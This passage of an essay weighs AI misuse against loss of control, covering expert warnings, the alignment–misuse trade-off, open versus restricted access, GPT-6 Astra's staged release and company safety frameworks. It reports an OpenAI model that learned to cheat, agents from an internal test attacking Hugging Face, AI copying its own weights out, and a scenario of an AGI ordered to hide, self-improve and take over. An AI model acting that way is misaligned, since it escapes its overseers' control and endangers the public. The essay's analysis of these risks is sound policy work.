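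### Warnings from prominent researchers

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then said there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also responded, putting the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

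Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his examples of how it might happen, which include biological viruses and devastating cyberattacks, weapons that people also fear in misuse. Hinton puts them under loss of control because he imagines AI using them to get rid of us "if it wanted to". A ranking that sorted disasters by weapon instead of intent would count some of his 10% as risk from pathogens.

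None of these statements ranks the two risks. Hubinger could consistently think that extinction is more than 10% likely and that misuse is even more likely to kill a million people. Amodei's forecast that AI agents could take over the internet also covers only one danger. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, named both when he told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it was unacceptable to deploy models "that can be used against us or that could evade human control". In 2023 he signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't divide that risk by cause.

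Portfolio reports that the heads of the leading AI laboratories also expect much more progress than the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular panel of experts. This would affect how people rank the two risks even if everyone agreed about what very capable AI might do. Somebody who expects such AI in two years has reason to worry now about losing control of it, while somebody who expects it in 20 can concentrate on criminals first. The company heads may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they also have a commercial interest in investors believing that progress will be fast.

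Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims about extinction aren't scientific unless somebody could prove them wrong. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares unfalsifiable claims to religious arguments. She is right that Hubinger's figure is almost impossible to test. Even if it is correct, survival is still the most likely result, so surviving wouldn't disprove it, and if the worst happens, nobody will be left to check. The Delphi forecasts are somewhat easier to check, since in 2030 we can count how many of the 24 risks have led to catastrophes, but even this won't show whether any single figure was correct.

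Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes a more specific objection in the same report. He compares building a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. This is a good reason to doubt that either an AI or a terrorist with a chatbot could easily kill everyone with a plague. Because the objection applies equally to both risks, it doesn't show which is larger.

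## Do measures against one risk increase the other?

Measures against one risk can increase the other. Training an AI to do what people want should make a takeover less likely, but it also makes the AI more useful to anyone who wants to do harm. Keeping the best models away from criminals means that only a few companies and governments have them. Anyone who ranks one risk first therefore needs to know how the measures against it will affect the other.

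### How alignment could help attackers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They consider an AGI capable enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from people's, it might take over. If it faithfully serves a small group, that group could use it to subjugate everyone else. And if many people each have access to such a system, any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

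The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks alignment increases the risk of misuse by definition, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think he concludes this too quickly. An AGI could instead be aligned with the goals of everyone it might harm, so there would be no outsiders for it to sacrifice. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Or it might obey well enough to help with one terrible attack while still being likely to take over.

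Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI has goals that match its owner's today but don't change when the owner's do. A dynamically aligned AI keeps following its owner's wishes as they change. Somebody who wants to conquer a country will have to revise the plan many times, so dynamic alignment is more useful for misuse. Static alignment limits such plans, but a statically aligned AI can become misaligned as people's goals change.

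In principle, then, researchers could reduce the risk of a takeover without helping attackers. They could try to build AI that relies on learned habits instead of long-range planning, or give it goals with a natural end, such as finishing this month's accounts. They could also align it with a very broad group of people.

Companies use learning from feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. People or another AI compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to bioterrorists as well as students. Harmlessness is supposed to counteract this, but users often find ways around it, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it cheaply. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one such method, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

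Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering the patterns of activity inside it. An operator who can strengthen the pattern for honesty can also strengthen the one for dishonesty. For now this requires access to the model's internals, so the danger comes mainly from developers and from people who have downloaded or stolen the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it is given unusual or hostile inputs. This research makes models harder to trick and doesn't enable misuse as directly.

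The conflict is most obvious when an AI receives a terrible order. An AGI with firm goals of its own could refuse, and would probably be capable enough to stop people from overriding its refusal. But safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect it, and those people could include a thief or a dictator. Similarly, making AI less able to act independently lowers the risk of a takeover but also removes the AI's ability to resist misuse.

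Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their case against current methods is speculative. They expect more misuse mainly because nobody could use a completely unaligned AI for a complicated attack, since it wouldn't follow the plan.

This argument is convincing for the first steps in alignment but less so for later ones. Attackers don't need a perfectly reliable AI, since they can check its results, as the Chinese state group checked Claude's. Once a model is obedient enough to help criminals, research into whether it is hiding goals from its developer may add very little to what criminals can do with it.

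Research that reduces the risk of loss of control can be worth doing even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose loss of control has a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects, misuse has a 2% chance, and the two are independent. A research programme that halves the first risk lowers the total risk unless it raises the misuse risk above about 7%. If the risk from loss of control started at only 2%, halving it would increase the total risk once the misuse risk rose above 3%. The more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the more extra misuse risk they should accept to prevent it.

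### Nielsen's case against making alignment the goal

Nielsen has a more radical objection to alignment research, because he sees the basic danger as the power of superintelligent AI, whoever wields it. There may be a cheap way to kill most of humanity that nobody has found yet, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Superintelligent AI might quickly discover such a recipe, even if people would have taken centuries to find it or would never have found it.

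He thinks aligning one system won't help much, because other people will build systems without the same restrictions. Unrestricted AI is easier to build because it has a clear aim, to understand the world as deeply as possible, while a restricted system needs rules about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and people disagree about those rules and keep changing them. Armies, some open-source groups and people who value truth for its own sake will want unrestricted AI.

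Nielsen also thinks that alignment research brings the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the safety researcher Paul Christiano developed from the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product. Its success helped start a race among companies, so work meant to make AI safer sped up the development of more powerful AI. Nielsen fears that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely.

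He argues that companies will pay for much of this work anyway, because customers want AI that does as they ask. Hardly anyone makes money by stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. He therefore advises people to work on what the market neglects, such as governance, defences and ways to slow AI down. He compares this to fire safety, which takes much more than safer matches. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. Much of that protection is built into buildings, and people developed it over thousands of years.

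Some readers took Nielsen to be saying that misuse is the bigger problem. He emphatically denies this, and says he isn't predicting that AI will stay under control either. He concedes in a footnote that calling his subject misuse is "in some sense literally true", but thinks the label misses the point, because how people approach one danger strongly affects the other. The denial is fair, since he never claims that criminals are more likely than AI to cause the catastrophe. But much of his advice is what someone who ranked misuse first would give, namely to put less emphasis on alignment and more on society's defences. The main difference is that he also favours a pause or slowdown, which would help with both dangers.

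In a June 2025 postscript to the essay, Nielsen responds to a common complaint that he seemed to want uncontrolled superintelligence. He says that alignment may well be necessary, but that controlling an AI does not by itself make people safe from what the AI makes possible.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder objection. If a single superintelligent AI ends up dominating the world, everything depends on its goals, so alignment becomes an end in itself. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that the market would still supply plenty of it. He thinks alignment work has so far brought forward the time when a single AI could dominate, but has probably also made that outcome less likely. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and says he wishes he knew what people should do instead.

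He thinks the best sceptical reply is that society will adapt as problems appear, with AI's help, as it has to most technologies. He expects this to work well at first but doubts that institutions can keep up with a sudden leap. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The weakest part of Nielsen's case is his confidence that the market will supply enough alignment. Customers notice when a product ignores their instructions, but they can't see whether a model inside the laboratory has learned to cheat, as OpenAI's research model had before the attack on Hugging Face. His argument is therefore much stronger against research that makes products better at following instructions than against research into detecting hidden goals or containing agents.

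It also seems that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than a controlled one, other things being equal, because laws and defences would have to work against the AI itself without its owners' help. But if alignment research also brings superintelligence forward by several years, governments would have less time to prepare for either kind of catastrophe.

### What if obedient AI spreads?

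Some people who expect alignment to succeed still expect a disaster. Their argument has four steps:

1. The first AGIs will probably obey the people in charge of them. Those people like power, and it seems easier to build an AI that follows instructions than one that acts on humanity's values.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first owners probably won't stop others from building AGI. They would need to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which could start a nuclear war.
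3. AGI that can improve itself will therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. Eventually one of them will order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever strikes first will probably win, so even owners who would prefer peace have a reason not to wait.

The chance of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.5% chance of ordering one in any year, the chance of at least one attack within 20 years is about 39% with five owners and more than 99% with 50.

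The second and fourth steps seem to conflict. If the first owner can't stop the others, the first attacker shouldn't find it easy to defeat everyone else later. The usual answer is that such an attack might be possible but so bloody that decent owners would put it off, while a ruthless one might not. That removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument depend on attackers having a large advantage, which is plausible in biology and much less certain elsewhere.

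Owners would also have very capable advisers, since an AGI that foresaw a ruinous war could warn all sides and help them negotiate. Nuclear deterrence offers some hope too, because nine states have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. But it is weak evidence about a world with hundreds of owners, some of whom might be hard to identify after an attack. The most promising solution is probably for the first few owners to agree to stop AGI from spreading further, while sharing its benefits widely enough that other countries accept the deal. That agreement would leave a handful of people with extraordinary power.

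### Restricted or open access?

Restricting access makes misuse by large numbers of people harder, but it gives more power to those who still have access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody can be trusted with a monopoly on aligned AGI. Even well-intentioned developers might have to obey a government that wanted to use the system against its opponents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access gives 10,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance each of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly risk is then about 9.5%. If only ten organisations had access, and each had a 0.1% chance a year of using it to seize lasting power, the yearly risk would be about 1%. Restricting access would make a catastrophe far less likely. But people could probably recover from most attacks by criminals, whereas a well-armed dictatorship might last indefinitely.

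The best evidence for restriction is how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such agents, however good the original safeguards were, and if they are right, nobody will be able to recall the weights after release.

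Nielsen nevertheless supports open frontier models, reluctantly and with low confidence, because outsiders can test them more aggressively and publish what they find. With closed models, the company does the testing itself or gives limited access to outside organisations that want to stay on good terms with it. This is a strong argument for open models as a defence against loss of control, because independent researchers might find a hidden fault that the developer missed. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, where he warns that AI will make terrible weapons easier to build.

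One way to reduce that tension is to strengthen society's defences while AI spreads. Nielsen points to d/acc, proposed by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The "d" can stand for defence or decentralisation. Buterin favours technologies that make people harder to attack without giving a central authority more power, such as secure software and better protection against infection. This is probably the best case for openness because it accounts for the threats from both criminals and dictators. However, it works only if the defences are ready before the dangerous capability, and they might not be ready in time for an engineered pathogen.

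Open models also help ordinary defenders, as when Hugging Face used one during the July attack. The effect of openness on loss of control is unclear, because more people can study a model's faults but more people can also run it carelessly. Restricting outside access does not stop a system from escaping before anyone outside the company has used it.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

As a compromise, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but held back its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made it the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level.

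OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 1 September 2026 it announced that only a small group of "alpha testers" would have the model's full cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with this group before giving more defenders access. On 3 September it released Astra without those abilities, first to organisations in its Daybreak security programme and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

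According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak's Blue tier offers general models adapted for defensive work, and its Red tier offers specialised models that refuse fewer risky tasks. On 5 November OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse them.

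Defenders seem to have gained a lot from this head start. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The work on 948 flaws or possible flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. News reports differ on whether the model built working exploits for all of them or just prepared fixes. A fix protects everyone who installs it, including people who could never have joined Daybreak.

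The head start won't last. If open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up in cyber, attackers could have something like Astra's abilities by March or April 2027. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for small security teams, which may struggle to get into the top tier. But releasing everything at once would have given attackers the stronger model too, so the complaint doesn't show that OpenAI should have done that.

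The staged release also leaves OpenAI to decide which companies and governments get a powerful weapon first. Giving the US government early access may help protect American power stations and hospitals, but it could also help with espionage. This is still far from the power needed for lasting dominance, but the same arrangement would be much more worrying for an AI that could run an army.

Limits on customers' access would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. OpenAI's other precautions for Astra address that problem more directly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of how the model uses tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work was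 meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

GPT-6 Cyber is a practical example of the trade-off in alignment. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Part of the training imitated the July incident. An AI that hacks only what its user tells it to hack is less likely to attack a bystander, but more useful to anyone who steals an authorised account. OpenAI therefore added stricter identity and account checks. These safeguards against misuse become more important as the model becomes more capable and obedient.

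### Measures that help with both

Not every measure forces a choice. These are the likely effects of six measures on misuse through broad access, on loss of control and on power concentration:

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | Lower | Lower | Possibly higher |
| Defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | Lower | Somewhat lower | Little effect |
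| Incident reporting | Lower | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| Less racing between developers | Lower | Lower | Depends on who slows down |
| More obedient AI | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Open release of powerful models | Higher | Unclear | Lower |

Good security stops thieves from copying a model's weights, and can also stop the model from copying itself out of the company. Yet companies have a poor record on security. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on securing weights. The main drawback of better security is that it also helps a company or state keep powerful AI to itself.

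Defences against pandemics work much the same way whether a terrorist or an AI released the pathogen. Software fixes also protect against both people and AIs, since the agents in the July attack used the same kinds of weakness as criminals do. But a very capable AI blocked by one good defence would look for another way to attack, so these measures probably do more against misuse than against such an AI.

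Incident reporting helps because one company's announcement can prompt others to check their own records, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic and Meta. Reports about criminals can also lead other developers to find the same accounts or methods on their own services. Companies would need to keep some details confidential until others had fixed the weakness, since attackers could use a full public report to exploit it.

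Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that social measures often reduce one risk without increasing the other, and see this as a reason to prefer them to narrow technical work. Besides slowing the race, they suggest independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm and customer identity checks. They expect such measures to affect misuse more than a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who wants to do harm, who has access and who is watching, whereas institutions could do little about a powerful enough AI once it began to act. Assessments for loss of control therefore need to include models that a company uses only internally, and to take place before the company gives them much freedom.

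A government that adopted all these measures would still have to decide whether to allow open release of the most capable models, how far AI should obey its owner, and how to divide its research budget. Ranking the two risks is most useful for these decisions.

### How companies and laws treat the two risks

At least 12 AI companies have published or announced frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage severe risks from their best models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, for Anthropic, was 34%. The scores for three kinds of protection show how differently companies treat misuse and loss of control:

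| Protection | Main danger | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of models | Both | 0% | 74% |
| Safeguards for released models | Misuse | 10% | 40% |
| Evidence that a model won't escape control | Loss of control | 0% | 30% |

The median for the last kind was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, without saying what they would do if a model became dangerous before that research succeeded.

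They are also vaguer about how much harm from loss of control they would accept. xAI's framework set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to say what level of misalignment risk was acceptable because it considered its thresholds exploratory. Cohere left out AI autonomy, arguing that the research on it was immature. OpenAI was more specific than most and separately tracked several abilities that could lead to loss of control, including replication and undermining safeguards.

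The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. They also cover an older version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the 12 scored. Still, the gap between the two risks' scores is probably too large for these problems to explain. A better explanation is that companies can borrow security practices from other industries and test whether a filter blocks questions about weapons, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a very capable AI is free of hidden goals.

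The law treats the two risks more evenly. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. This matters because loss of control could begin before a model is released. But a vague framework is hard to violate, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

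Some frameworks allow a company to relax its standards if its competitors are careless. Under its 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since a second supplier adds little if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But it is a bad argument about loss of control, because one company's carelessness doesn't make another company's system safer. If two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system, the total risk is almost 2%.
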